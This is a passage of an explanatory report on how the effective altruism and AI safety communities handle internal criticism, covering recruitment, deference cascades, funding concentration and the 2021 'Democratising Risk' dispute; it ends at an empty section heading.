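# Dissent and Conformity in the AI Safety and Effective Altruism Communities

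## What suppression means and which communities are meant

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find and act on the best ways to do good. Its members give to global health charities, campaign for farmed animals and, in growing numbers, work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The AI safety community, which partly overlaps with EA, consists of the researchers, organisations, funders and online forums concerned with preventing severe harm from advanced AI.

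People in both communities say they want to hear where they are wrong, but critics have for years accused them of punishing or ignoring anyone who tells them. Some critics are insiders, such as the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who said in 2021 that colleagues had urged them not to publish a paper critical of their field. Defenders reply that this is one of the few movements that pay people to attack their ideas. They call the practice red-teaming, which here means criticism that a community or organisation commissions of its own ideas.

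### The communities and their institutions

A third group, the rationalist community, formed in the late 2000s around the website LessWrong. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote extensively about how to reason better and why a machine smarter than people might destroy them. AI safety grew out of the rationalist and EA communities, according to *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025), a LessWrong post with a mostly favorable view of the result.

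*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* makes the stronger claim that several overlapping communities have merged into one, with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Two ideas besides EA hold it together. One is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The other is longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The paper draws its evidence from the community's web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It opens with a hypothetical student who finds the community through a campus group, picks a career under its influence, and then reads its research on its forums after work. Someone on that path may get their friends, job and reading from the same community, and so have more to lose by falling out with it. Still, people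 who share these practices can hold different opinions, and many AI safety researchers have never called themselves effective altruists.

People disagree about where the AI safety community ends. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call the simplest definition the Safety Conception: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They argue that this definition fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk. The choice of definition matters for any complaint about how the community treats dissent. On the broad definition, a scholar who studies biased hiring software is a member of the community that ignores her, but if "AI safety" means only work on catastrophe, she is an outsider from the neighbouring field of AI ethics.

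Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, warn against treating AI ethics and AI safety as opposed camps, since people disagree along many lines that cut across both. They also record complaints from each side. Ethics researchers say that safety researchers dismiss their expertise, and safety researchers say that they are punished socially and professionally for raising concerns in good faith. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), experts attributed the divide more to poor access to each other's knowledge and people than to disagreement about what matters, though one participant remarked that "the safety groups have money and presence". Silence between the fields is therefore weak evidence of suppression, since poor access could also explain it. A charge of suppression is stronger when the critic shares the community's aims and belongs to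 its networks.

A few institutions come up often. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences and the EA Forum, the movement's main site for public argument. LessWrong is the equivalent site for rationalists and much of the AI safety community. Readers of both sites vote on posts and comments, and the votes determine a score, called karma, for each post, comment and user. 80,000 Hours gives career advice. Rethink Priorities does research, including surveys of effective altruists.

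EA and AI safety also share their largest funder, Open Philanthropy. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, it has supported both AI safety and the effective altruism community itself. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and reports that it has given over $4 billion with Good Ventures and has funded AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). One organisation therefore pays for much of the research and also helps to pay for the community that is supposed to criticise that research.

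### Five stages of a criticism

Most of the criticisms at issue are heterodox, meaning they object to a belief, method or leader that most influential members of the community accept. ConcernedEAs, a pseudonymous group of members, distinguished shallow critiques, which ask for adjustments within accepted assumptions, from deep ones, which challenge those assumptions or leading figures.

For an objection to do any good, somebody has to form it and voice it, other people have to see it and answer it on its merits, and, where it is right, someone has to act on it. It can fail at any of these points. Suppose a junior researcher, Mara, works at an AI safety charity that relies on a much-quoted estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The estimate counts one of its inputs twice. (Mara, the charity and the estimate are all invented.)

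1. Formed. Mara thinks the number looks odd, remembers that three people she admires have endorsed it, and doesn't check. This is deference: adopting a view because someone trusted holds it, without judging the arguments oneself. If the three had also followed one another, each setting aside private doubts, the result is an information cascade, a run of people who each follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence.
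2. Voiced. She does check, finds the error and writes it up. Her employer's grant is due for renewal, so the write-up stays on her laptop. Withholding a view one holds because one expects a cost for voicing it is self-censorship.
3. Seen. She posts it on the EA Forum. A few early readers dislike the title and vote it down, and it drops off the front page before anybody who could check the arithmetic has opened it.
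4. Answered on its merits. The post draws forty comments. Most of them ask whether Mara is value-aligned, that is, whether she shares the community's goals and ways of reasoning. Nobody opens the spreadsheet.
5. Acted on. The author of the estimate agrees with her and thanks her in public. The charity's funder goes on using the old figure for two more years, because replacing it would mean reopening a dozen grants.

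The early failures are much harder to study than the late ones. Votes, comments and budgets leave a record, but an objection that Mara never formed, or formed and kept on her laptop, leaves none unless somebody asks her. A forum can therefore be full of lively criticism whether a great deal of other criticism has been lost or none has.

### Suppression and its neighbours

Suppression means stopping or penalising a criticism for reasons other than its quality. A reader who votes a post down out of loyalty to its target contributes to suppression, even if she doesn't intend to. Rejecting a criticism after working through its argument and misunderstanding it is a mistake but not suppression, since the reader was trying to judge its quality.

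Suppression is not always easy to distinguish from a judgment of quality. An audience's shared values can make an idea look implausible before anyone weighs the evidence. Evelyn Fox Keller argued that this happened to the geneticist Barbara McClintock's unorthodox proposals about genetic transposition, a case included in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002). McClintock's doubters would presumably have said they were judging the quality of her work.

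Neglect is different again, because people don't engage with the criticism. For example, Julie Nelson published a feminist critique of economics in one of the discipline's prominent journals in 1995, but Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, found hardly any references to it in mainstream economics journals. Mainstream economists did publish contrary views of what economics is for, but Lari does not count these as replies because they disagree without giving a counterargument.

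AI safety researchers may also neglect to check each other's work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. This was a pilot with a single coder, and the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks runs up to about 28 percent, so it can show little more than that checking is uncommon. It gives no reason to think anyone prevented a replication, and checking other people's work earns little credit in most of AI research.

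Comparing critical pieces with orthodox pieces of the same quality would help distinguish neglect from suppression. If readers overlook both about equally often, the cause is scarce attention. If they overlook only the critical ones, something other than quality explains the difference. A similar comparison can distinguish suppression from moderation, in which a site's staff remove a post or ban a user for breaking a rule of conduct, such as one against insults or publishing private information. Banning a rude critic is moderation if the staff would also have banned an equally rude defender.

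### Four explanations for the same silence

A newcomer who reads the EA Forum for a month might find few heterodox critiques and notice that those had little effect. At least four things could explain this.

There may be real penalties. Critics lose grants, jobs, invitations or friends because of what they said, and others take note.

Members may fear the penalties even if nobody would impose them. When fear of a penalty leads people across a group to censor themselves, the result is called a chilling effect, whether or not the fear is well founded. The two cases look alike from outside. Unfounded fear lasts longer under pluralistic ignorance, in which most members misjudge what most other members think, so each doubter supposes that she is nearly alone.

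Alternatively, people who disagreed may have left or never joined, and those who remain may be saying exactly what they believe.

Finally, the community may have considered the critics' arguments and rejected them because they were weak, in which case it is working as it should.

These explanations call for different remedies. Critics who face real penalties need protection, while people whose fears are unfounded need to see that critics come to no harm. Sorting may call for different recruiting, if it needs a remedy, and correct rejection needs none. All of these explanations can be true at once, since a community might rightly reject nine bad objections and still punish the author of the tenth. Testimony alone can't settle which ones apply, because people whose weak arguments have failed often feel suppressed, and those who suppress a strong argument usually believe it is weak.

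### Longino's four conditions

Saying that a community handles criticism badly requires some idea of what handling it well would look like, and the philosopher Helen Longino offers one. In her view, data support a theory only through background assumptions, some of which have no evidence behind them. The only check on these assumptions is critical interaction, within a scientific community or between communities. Rolin (2021) lists the conditions this criticism needs to be effective: publicly recognised venues, uptake of criticism, shared standards, and tempered equality of intellectual authority.

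Venues, such as the journals and conferences Lee and Schunn give as examples, are the easiest to provide. In AI safety, forums serve as some of these venues because researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes.

Uptake is more demanding. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Longino defines it as a change over time in community members' beliefs that is sensitive to the critical discussion. Lee and Schunn add that members can respond with new data, reasons and arguments. A community that published every critic and gave some of them prizes, but never replied or changed its views, would have venues without uptake.

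Shared standards must be public, so that critics can find out what would count as a good objection. Tempered equality means that any perspective is initially presumed able to contribute, but people can lose equal standing by failing to engage or to respond to criticism themselves.

In Mara's case, venues affect whether people can voice an objection and see it, shared standards affect whether they answer it on its merits, and uptake affects whether the answer makes any difference. The four conditions do little about objections that nobody forms, although Longino also holds, as Rolin notes, that vigorous criticism needs a diversity of perspectives. Longino was writing about sciences, but EA also makes grants. A grantmaker with a deadline has to decide before the argument is over, so Longino's conditions suit a research forum better than a grants committee.

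Even a community that met all four would leave some objections unanswered, partly for lack of time. Lari points out that shared standards also limit the criticism a community must attend to, since only objections that bear on its goals demand a reply. Yet Longino also wants those goals to be open to criticism, and an objection to a goal does nothing to help the community reach it. Lari responds by distinguishing work within a research project, where people may set aside criticism that does not serve the project's goal, from discussion of whether the goal is worth having, where they must consider such criticism if the critic appeals to some reasonable conception of what inquiry is for.

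The distinction applies fairly well to EA. The objection that a malaria estimate leaves out the cost of delivery belongs to the first discussion, and the objection that nobody should rank good causes by a single measure belongs to the second. An analyst in the middle of costing bed nets can reasonably ignore the second objection that week because it doesn't help with the task, but that reason doesn't justify the movement as a whole in continuing to ignore it.

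Some dissent also does harm. For decades contrarian research, much of it paid for by tobacco companies, kept alive a dispute about smoking that the evidence had settled. Miller proposes in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* that dissent is inappropriate when it arises from a politically illegitimate process, spreads the risks of error unjustly, or sets its standards of evidence outside a workable range. He illustrates the last condition with an industry researcher who saw nearly all his ladybugs die after eight days on a genetically modified corn. The researcher repeated the experiment, stopped recording on day seven and declared the corn safe. Philosophers disagree about how to respond to such cases. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think it misguided and dangerous to target dissent that seems problematic, while Nash argues in *In defense of “targeting”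 some dissent about science* that doing so is sometimes the best option available.

Miller grants that dissent can be useful even when it loses, because it may expose weak points in the accepted theory. He also raises a problem for Longino, which is that someone has to judge that the dissenters have stopped listening and that everyone else may move on. In a small community where critics, reviewers and funders all know one another, that judgement can easily fall to the people whose work the dissenters objected to.

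## How agreement forms without pressure: recruitment, deference and departure

A community can come to share an opinion without pressure on anyone. This can happen if it attracts people who already lean towards the opinion, its employers hire those who hold it, its members trust the same few thinkers, and those who come to disagree leave. A visitor would then hear very little dissent, even if every member were honest and every employer reasonable.

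### Joining

People who recruit for a cause tend to look for people like themselves. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a post on recruiting for AI safety, jokes about a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" in which a newcomer multiplies their impact by bringing in "two other people like me". The post objects that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research. A field that grows by recruiting people "like me" also copies its early members' opinions along with their enthusiasm.

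Local groups have a related incentive. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's founders, has pointed out that a group can count the new AI safety researchers it produces much more easily than the people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. According to *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, people in reading groups may skim the texts, or notice that they are confused, and still leave believing the conclusions. The post acknowledges that people might do useful work without understanding the whole case for it. That is probably true of much engineering, but people who don't understand the case will find it hard to notice if it is wrong.

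Recruitment can produce a misleading consensus even when recruits are careful. Suppose a thousand students hear an argument for a false claim, and each has a 70 percent chance of judging it correctly. About 300 will find it convincing. If only those 300 join, everyone in the resulting community will have come to believe the claim honestly. If the claim were true, about 700 would join, and they would also all agree. A member who asks around therefore can't tell from the agreement alone whether the claim is true. She would need to know how many people heard the argument and didn't join.

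In an essay drawing on her experience of EA from 2015 to 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer saw signs of such narrowness in surveys of its members. In 2019, 81 percent of respondents favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes, compared with 23 percent of academic philosophers in a separate survey. Deontology, which puts duties first, attracted 3 percent of the EA respondents and 25 percent of the philosophers. Cremer suggested that either effective altruists were right and the philosophers wrong, or something else, such as pre-selection, shared reading or groupthink, had produced the agreement. Pre-selection seems enough to explain much of it, since a movement devoted to doing the most good will appeal to consequentialists from the start. The surveys can't show how many members changed their minds after joining.

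### Hiring for value alignment

Cremer mainly criticized EA's preference for value-aligned colleagues. She thought it followed from EA's own aims, since people who want the most good from each dollar don't want to spend their time debating first principles with colleagues. A team that agrees works quickly, but it has nobody to notice the assumptions its members share, so errors last longer. She argued that EA is too uncertain about what is valuable to accept that.

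She looked for a public definition of "value-aligned" and found none. The Centre for Effective Altruism had warned that less aligned people could "dilute" the movement, and other documents used the term for anything from supporting EA to sharing a general worldview. ConcernedEAs wrote more bluntly in *What actually is “value-alignment”?* that in practice the term usually means accepting a particular package of philosophical, political and methodological views, not just being dedicated to doing the most good.

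According to Cremer, this preference still allows plenty of argument. Critical thinking is one of the shared values, so disputing a cost estimate may make a candidate look more aligned, but a candidate who doubts that anyone should make such estimates looks like someone who "doesn't get it". An organisation could hire a dozen critics of the first kind and still have nobody who questions its central beliefs. Staff also move between the organisations that give money and those that receive it, which spreads one employer's idea of a good colleague to the others.

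There is a decent case for some of this screening. After three people left a forecasting organisation for a venture that its critics expected to speed up AI, one EA Forum commenter argued that researchers can share sensitive information with less worried colleagues only if those colleagues don't use it to profit from the AI boom. Another commenter, discussing whom the community should empower, thought that only some aspects of value alignment mattered for this kind of risk, and that the key factors were often emotional, such as a strong attraction to money. These arguments seem to support screening for motives and reliability rather than conclusions. An employer can reasonably ask whether an applicant will keep a secret, but has less reason to screen for whether she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent or 40 percent. She may be most useful if her estimate is far from everyone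 else's.

Cremer had no figures on how many applicants employers had rejected for their opinions, and she said she didn't know how far her mechanism operated in EA. In her later list of proposals, *EA Structural Reforms*, she suggested surveying cognitive diversity and hiring more people from outside EA to work at its institutions, though these were among the ideas she was less sure about. She was more confident that conferences should hold debates instead of fireside chats with leaders, and should invite academics who disagree with EA to give central talks.

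### Deference and cascades

The fireside chats bothered Cremer because she thought members deferred too readily to a few revered people. Deference is often sensible, since nobody has time to check every argument and someone who has spent ten years on a question usually knows more than a newcomer. But Cremer argued that junior members who are puzzled by a leader's decision can't easily tell whether they disagree with it or have failed to understand it, and that asking may make them look slow.

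One AI safety movement builder wrote that, after reading two prominent members' worries about movement building, they thought they should worry more too, roughly because the two were smarter and knew more about the community. Deferring to better-informed people is reasonable, but a third person who hears all three express concern has heard only two independent opinions. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) tried to avoid this problem by asking experts to answer from their own view of the world rather than defer to others.

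A simple example shows how much information a group can lose this way. People decide one after another whether a claim is true, and at the start it is equally likely to be true or false. Each person has private evidence that points to the right answer 70 percent of the time, independently of everyone else's. Each can see what earlier people chose, but not their evidence. Anyone who finds the overall evidence evenly balanced follows their own private evidence.

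The first person follows her own evidence. The second person also follows his own, because if it conflicts with her choice, he has one piece of evidence on each side and breaks the tie in favor of his own. If the two choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

If the first two people choose the same answer, the third should follow them even if her own evidence points the other way. She knows of two pieces of evidence for their answer and one against, which leaves a 70 percent chance that they are right. She would also have followed them if her evidence had agreed, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. Everyone after her therefore follows too, whatever their own evidence.

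Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They split with probability 0.42, and the process then starts again. The probability that the group eventually locks into the wrong answer is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16 percent. About 97 percent of groups have locked into an answer, right or wrong, by the time eight people have chosen.

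Each person in the example acts reasonably by following the others, since anyone deciding alone would be wrong 30 percent of the time and following roughly halves that risk. But a large group would do much better if its members pooled their evidence and went with the majority. Five people who do this are wrong about 16 percent of the time, which is about the same as a cascade of ten thousand people. With 25 people the error rate falls to less than 2 percent, and with 101 people to less than once in 70,000.

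Real communities differ from the example in some ways that make them less prone to cascades. EA members publish long arguments and often state probabilities instead of just picking a side. If the third person announced her probability, she would say 70 percent with contrary evidence and 93 percent with supporting evidence. The fourth could then work out what she had seen, and no cascade would form. But accepting a job or awarding a grant is a yes-or-no decision, and long arguments help only the people who read them.

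People also differ in how much they know. If the first person were an expert who was right 90 percent of the time, everyone else should follow her, and the group would be wrong only 10 percent of the time. This is a fair defence of deferring to experts, provided that they are experts on the question at hand and not just known for being clever.

Real people also tend to count heads, whereas the people in the example know that the hundredth follower adds no evidence. Members' evidence is rarely independent either, since they read the same books and forums. If 101 people all rely on one report that has a 70 percent chance of being right, their pooled opinion still has only a 70 percent chance of being right. Pooling also can't correct the 300 students who joined after finding a false claim convincing, because the other 700, who had all the contrary evidence, didn't join.

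MacAskill, one of the movement's leaders, told a member who had written about a similar experience that he too had felt what seemed like social pressure to hold particular beliefs. His examples were high estimates of existential risk from AI and non-causal decision theory, a family of views on which a choice can matter for reasons other than what it causes. He worried most that he might have had very different views in a different social environment. He mentioned no penalty for disagreeing, and no one who had threatened one. He thought the problem came from a group trying both to find the truth and to change the world, because someone who believes the end of the world is imminent will see a person who disagrees as useless at best and harmful at worst.

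MacAskill added that core researchers are often much more uncertain than the general mood suggests. If so, some members may be deferring to confidence that the people they admire don't have. This is one person's impression, but he knows many of those researchers and has little obvious reason to exaggerate the pressure.

### Leaving

Cremer expected people who felt out of place to leave or never join, and said that some readers of her draft gave this as their reason for doing so. She had chosen these readers, so their answers can't show how common this is. Surveys find a link between the causes members favour and how satisfied they are with the community, as one would expect if dissatisfied members were leaving.

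A few departures can substantially change the apparent balance of opinion in a group. Suppose 80 of 100 members accept a belief and 20 doubt it. If half the doubters leave, agreement rises from 80 to 89 percent although nobody has changed their mind, and each remaining doubter has fewer allies. Doubters may leave without being pressured, since someone who concludes that the danger from AI is small has a good reason to work on malaria instead.

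Critics also gather among themselves. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who study technology and society, told Hendrix (2024) in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that they had edited a special issue of the journal *First Monday* for papers about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher. Earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative about the communities they described, or too quick to generalise. Burrell and Metcalf saw this as pressure and arranged a more supportive process in which contributors reviewed one another's papers. AI safety researchers criticised in some of the papers might say that the contributors had found a friendlier audience.

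*Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 papers on AI safety from 2020 to 2025 and found that 97.1 percent appeared at venues for machine learning and language processing. Three subjects accounted for 72 percent of the papers: the inner workings of models, attacks on them, and training them to behave. These figures show narrow attention but give little evidence about conformity of belief, since researchers may agree about which subjects deserve study while disagreeing about the answers.

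### The ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), a paper in the special issue, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues asked how social, intellectual and organisational practices create and sustain the AI safety community. Navaie describes the paper as an ethnography. Ahmed told Hendrix that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into EA and AI safety. She had long noticed a tight-knit group at AI events and wanted to know how the money would affect it. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November. Ahmed had wondered whether the community would dissolve, but it grew.

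Several of her observations are about how people join. Some computer science professors took money from Bankman-Fried's fund to buy time away from teaching, and treated it as just another grant, without looking into the ideas behind it. She and some colleagues also saw forum users advise one another to play down a project's link to EA. And she kept meeting people in EA-branded clothing who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

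The paper concludes that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other, because recruits produce research that draws in more recruits. Moral convictions and claims to knowledge become hard to separate, so outsiders need to understand the culture to judge the claims. Navaie adds that the study notes a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, which he takes as a warning of monoculture.

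This is a plausible account of how a community could come to agree without coercing anyone, but it can't establish that these practices, rather than good arguments, explain the agreement. One would want a comparison to test that, and the authors deliberately left parallel communities such as AI ethics mostly aside. High-energy physicists also train their successors, read one another's papers and rely on reputation, and few people conclude from this that their results are wrong. Taking part also doesn't show what someone believes. The people in EA clothing who disagreed with some of the ideas would have looked like ordinary members to anyone who hadn't talked to them.

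Ahmed is also sceptical of the AI safety view. She told Hendrix that policymakers who attend to speculative risks lose time they could spend on problems with testable solutions, and in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* she called the view a "pretty niche set of ideas". Her scepticism doesn't make the observations false, but reviewers drawn from the same special issue were perhaps less likely than a sympathetic insider to ask whether the community had converged because it was right.

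### Too much agreement or too little?

Some members think EA conforms too little. In November 2025 a contributor to the EA Forum argued that when effective altruists err, they tend to be too iconoclastic. The contributor compared expert consensus to the stock market, which is often wrong but hard to beat. Experts are often wrong too, but that gives no particular person a reason to think she can correct them without adding worse errors of her own. Overturning even one established view takes a great deal of work, and someone who rejects many at once can't have done the work for all of them. The contributor recommended publishing in academic journals, where people outside the movement would test its ideas.

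A commenter replied that effective altruists already do this, and that most of the ten most published authors on global catastrophic risk have some connection with EA. The contributor answered that such papers generally assume some probability of human-level AI and don't examine the technical case for it. The two also disagreed about whether members commonly discuss the possibility that current methods won't lead to human-level AI.

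This complaint can be reconciled with Cremer's. Members of a group can reject the views of most outside experts while agreeing closely with one another, and someone who adopts a startling opinion because everyone around her holds it is both contrarian and conformist. Cremer also complained that effective altruists trust their own leaders more than they trust academic experts. Both critics want members to give more weight to informed outsiders. They would disagree about how to treat an insider with a radical new objection. Cremer would want people to hear the insider out, while the Forum contributor would want the insider to do a lot of research first.

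Members may also agree because they have seen the same good evidence, as chemists do about the periodic table. Many effective altruists have read arguments about AI that most people haven't, and if those arguments are sound, we should expect their readers to agree. But these readers also chose to read the arguments and stayed in the community afterwards, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be. It would be stronger evidence if people who began as sceptics, or who had no social ties to the community, reached the same view after studying the arguments.

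The most informative cases may be people who know the arguments well and belong to the same circles but still disagree. MacAskill wrote that most researchers at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre close to EA, were fairly sceptical about existential risk from AI. If he was right, neither the shared evidence nor the social pressure was enough to make everyone agree.

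## How dependence on a few funders affects criticism

People who depend on grants may consider how funders would react before they voice an objection, and they have more reason to do so when most of the money comes from one source.

### Where the money comes from

Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that organisations guided by EA principles moved about $2 billion in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, moved about half of that. It provided a larger share, about five-sixths, of the money for work on global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics and dangerous AI. Coefficient spent about half of its money on these risks, or roughly $500 million, while all the other organisations together spent about a tenth of theirs, or roughly $100 million. These figures omit a few funders that didn't share their data.

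Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, keeps a list of funders for AI safety alone. These amounts come from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) as of 1 November 2026, and many are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
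| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders combined | about $17 million | about $53 million |

Coefficient's share of these totals falls from about 72 percent in 2025 to about 54 percent in 2026. The true share for 2026 may be lower, because the $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks.

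But the other funders in the table are less independent than they look. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Coefficient's grants, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the rest. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which a panel of evaluators advises a group of donors. BlueDot Impact, one of the five smaller funders, has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient. A researcher who had fallen out with Moskovitz couldn't assume that each of these funders was independent of him.

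Missing data can easily distort totals like these. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) first reported that EA grants had fallen steadily since 2022, but withdrew the finding after readers supplied figures for missing funders. Similar errors could considerably change the estimate of Coefficient's share, but they would have to be very large for Coefficient to be just an ordinary funder among many.

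### The argument from funding

Critics who think this concentration silences people rely on an argument with roughly these steps:

1. A few funders supply most of the money.
2. Many potential critics, or their employers, need that money now or expect to need it later.
3. Some of them believe that criticising a funder, or people the funder admires, might cost them a grant.
4. For some, the feared cost outweighs what they personally stand to gain by speaking.
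5. So some of them keep quiet, including some who are right.

The figures support the first premise. The second is plausible for full-time researchers at small charities, but much less so for tenured professors or people whose salaries come from outside the field.

The third premise is about what people believe, so the cues they see matter more than any funder's actual policy. One cue is the use of pseudonyms. ConcernedEAs, itself a pseudonym, asked why critical members have to use them. A newcomer who notices critics hiding their names may assume that those critics know of some danger. Warnings from senior colleagues are a stronger cue. Unexplained rejections are also a cue, because applicants can suspect that they were turned down for their criticism. Fear can cascade much as opinions do, even if nobody has ever seen a penalty.

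To illustrate the fourth premise, suppose Mara, the invented researcher who found an error in a much-quoted estimate, depends on a $100,000 grant. She thinks she has a 5 percent chance of losing the grant if she publishes, so her expected loss is 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000. She values the credit and satisfaction of publishing at $2,000. If she weighs only these two things, she stays silent, even if correcting the error would save her field $50,000. She would publish only if she thought the chance of losing the grant was below 2 percent, whatever the funder intends.

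When a writer publishes criticism that could upset a funder, her employer has more at stake than she does. If the funder gives the whole organisation $2 million, a perceived 1 percent chance of losing that money is an expected loss of $20,000, and the employer gets little of the credit for her article. A director may therefore discourage criticism that the writer was willing to publish.

Now suppose five funders each pay Mara $20,000. If only the one she criticises might object, her expected loss falls to 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000, and she publishes. But if she criticises something all five believe in, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of dropping her, her expected loss is $5,000 again. She is then more likely to lose at least one grant, with a 23 percent chance, but her chance of losing all five is about one in three million. If she needs the grants to pay her rent, the lower risk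 of losing all her funding may matter more to her than the expected loss.

Other funders can also replace a lost grant. Suppose one funder pays the full $100,000, and if it withdraws, each of four others has a 40 percent chance of taking over the grant. If the four decide independently, the chance that they all refuse is 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent, and Mara's expected loss falls to about $650. If they copy one another, they all refuse 60 percent of the time and her expected loss is $3,000, so most of the protection comes from the funders deciding independently.

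Some organisations already spread their risk across several funders. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). How much this protects FAR.AI depends on Coefficient's share of its funding.

The figures show how staying silent could benefit a researcher, but not how often it does. Many researchers care more about being right than Mara does, and good criticism can win its author a job or a prize.

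### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

The best-known case began on 28 December 2021, when Cremer and Kemp (2021) posted *Democratising Risk*, a 35-page paper about their own field. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argued that existing approaches to studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They thought the field struggled to accommodate different values, define its terms, deal with uncertainty and allow for the dangers of extreme measures against catastrophe.

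Cremer and Kemp mainly criticized what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they considered the most influential framework in the study of existential risk. They linked it to longtermism, utilitarianism and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. They also questioned the evidence for differential technological development, a policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. They wanted a more diverse field and more democratic policymaking about existential risks.

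In the EA Forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) described how the paper came about. It was the 28th version, and twenty or more people had reviewed drafts. The authors had sought out about half of these reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers with ties to EA lived up to the movement's ideals by arguing politely and improving the paper. Others alleged that the authors lacked rigour or had bad intentions.

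Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that the community was already diverse, welcomed criticism and had no dominant techno-utopian approach. According to Cremer, the same people then tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Many of them were senior scholars, who said privately that criticising central figures might make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether these concerns were warranted, but argued that a field was not free while its members acted on such fears. They said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and that many effective altruists had thanked them privately for writing something they wouldn't have dared to write themselves.

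William MacAskill replied in the thread that he was sorry to hear it. He said he had only skimmed the paper, but was "excited to fund or otherwise encourage" in-depth critical work on EA and longtermism, and gave an email address for anyone wanting support. Another grantmaker wrote that they wouldn't hold criticism like this against the authors or their institutions in any decision. A third commenter said that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds offered to fund critiques of popular ideas.

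The fullest defence of the funders came from a commenter who had spent three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism and was about to join Open Philanthropy. The Oxford institute had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of Open Philanthropy grants, so the commenter found it inconceivable that one paper would end that funding. The Cambridge centre didn't appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so Open Philanthropy had no grants there to cut. The commenter had looked for hard evidence of retaliation in EA and found none, but admitted to being more trusting than most people.

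Cremer largely agreed. She and Kemp had asked the senior scholars for their reasons, which they found unconvincing, and her own dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested that the funder would not retaliate. She was worried because people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and money had acted as if it would. Their situation resembles that of Mara's director. Even if Open Philanthropy had been entirely fair, the paper might have gone unpublished.

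The reviewers may also have disliked the paper for its faults. In one of the most upvoted comments, a reader called it poorly argued because it covered too much and gave little space to its opponents' answers, such as the case for differential technological development. Another reader said it misrepresented the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued for extreme surveillance only on the assumption that technology would otherwise very probably devastate civilisation, and who had discussed the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer answered that Bostrom had published the argument in a policy journal, beneath a box of policy implications, so it was fair to ask how readers would interpret it. She also said critics wanted the paper to be both narrower and more complete, a standard nobody applied to orthodox papers.

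A later commenter suggested another reason for the hostility, saying that Émile Torres, who had begun to attack longtermists in public, was originally a co-author. If so, some reviewers may have been reacting to Torres rather than to any threat to their funding. Nobody in the exchange confirmed the claim.

Cremer and Kemp kept the reviewers' names private, so outsiders can't tell whether those who "tried to prevent" publication gave firm advice or made threats. The account is good first-hand evidence that some senior people feared for their funding and passed the fear on to junior colleagues, but it gives no evidence that a funder penalised anyone. Cremer also wrote that a reviewer's identification with EA was the best predictor of a hostile reaction, but this was an impression based on about twenty people, many of whom she and Kemp had chosen because they were likely to be sceptical.

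### How funders have treated critics

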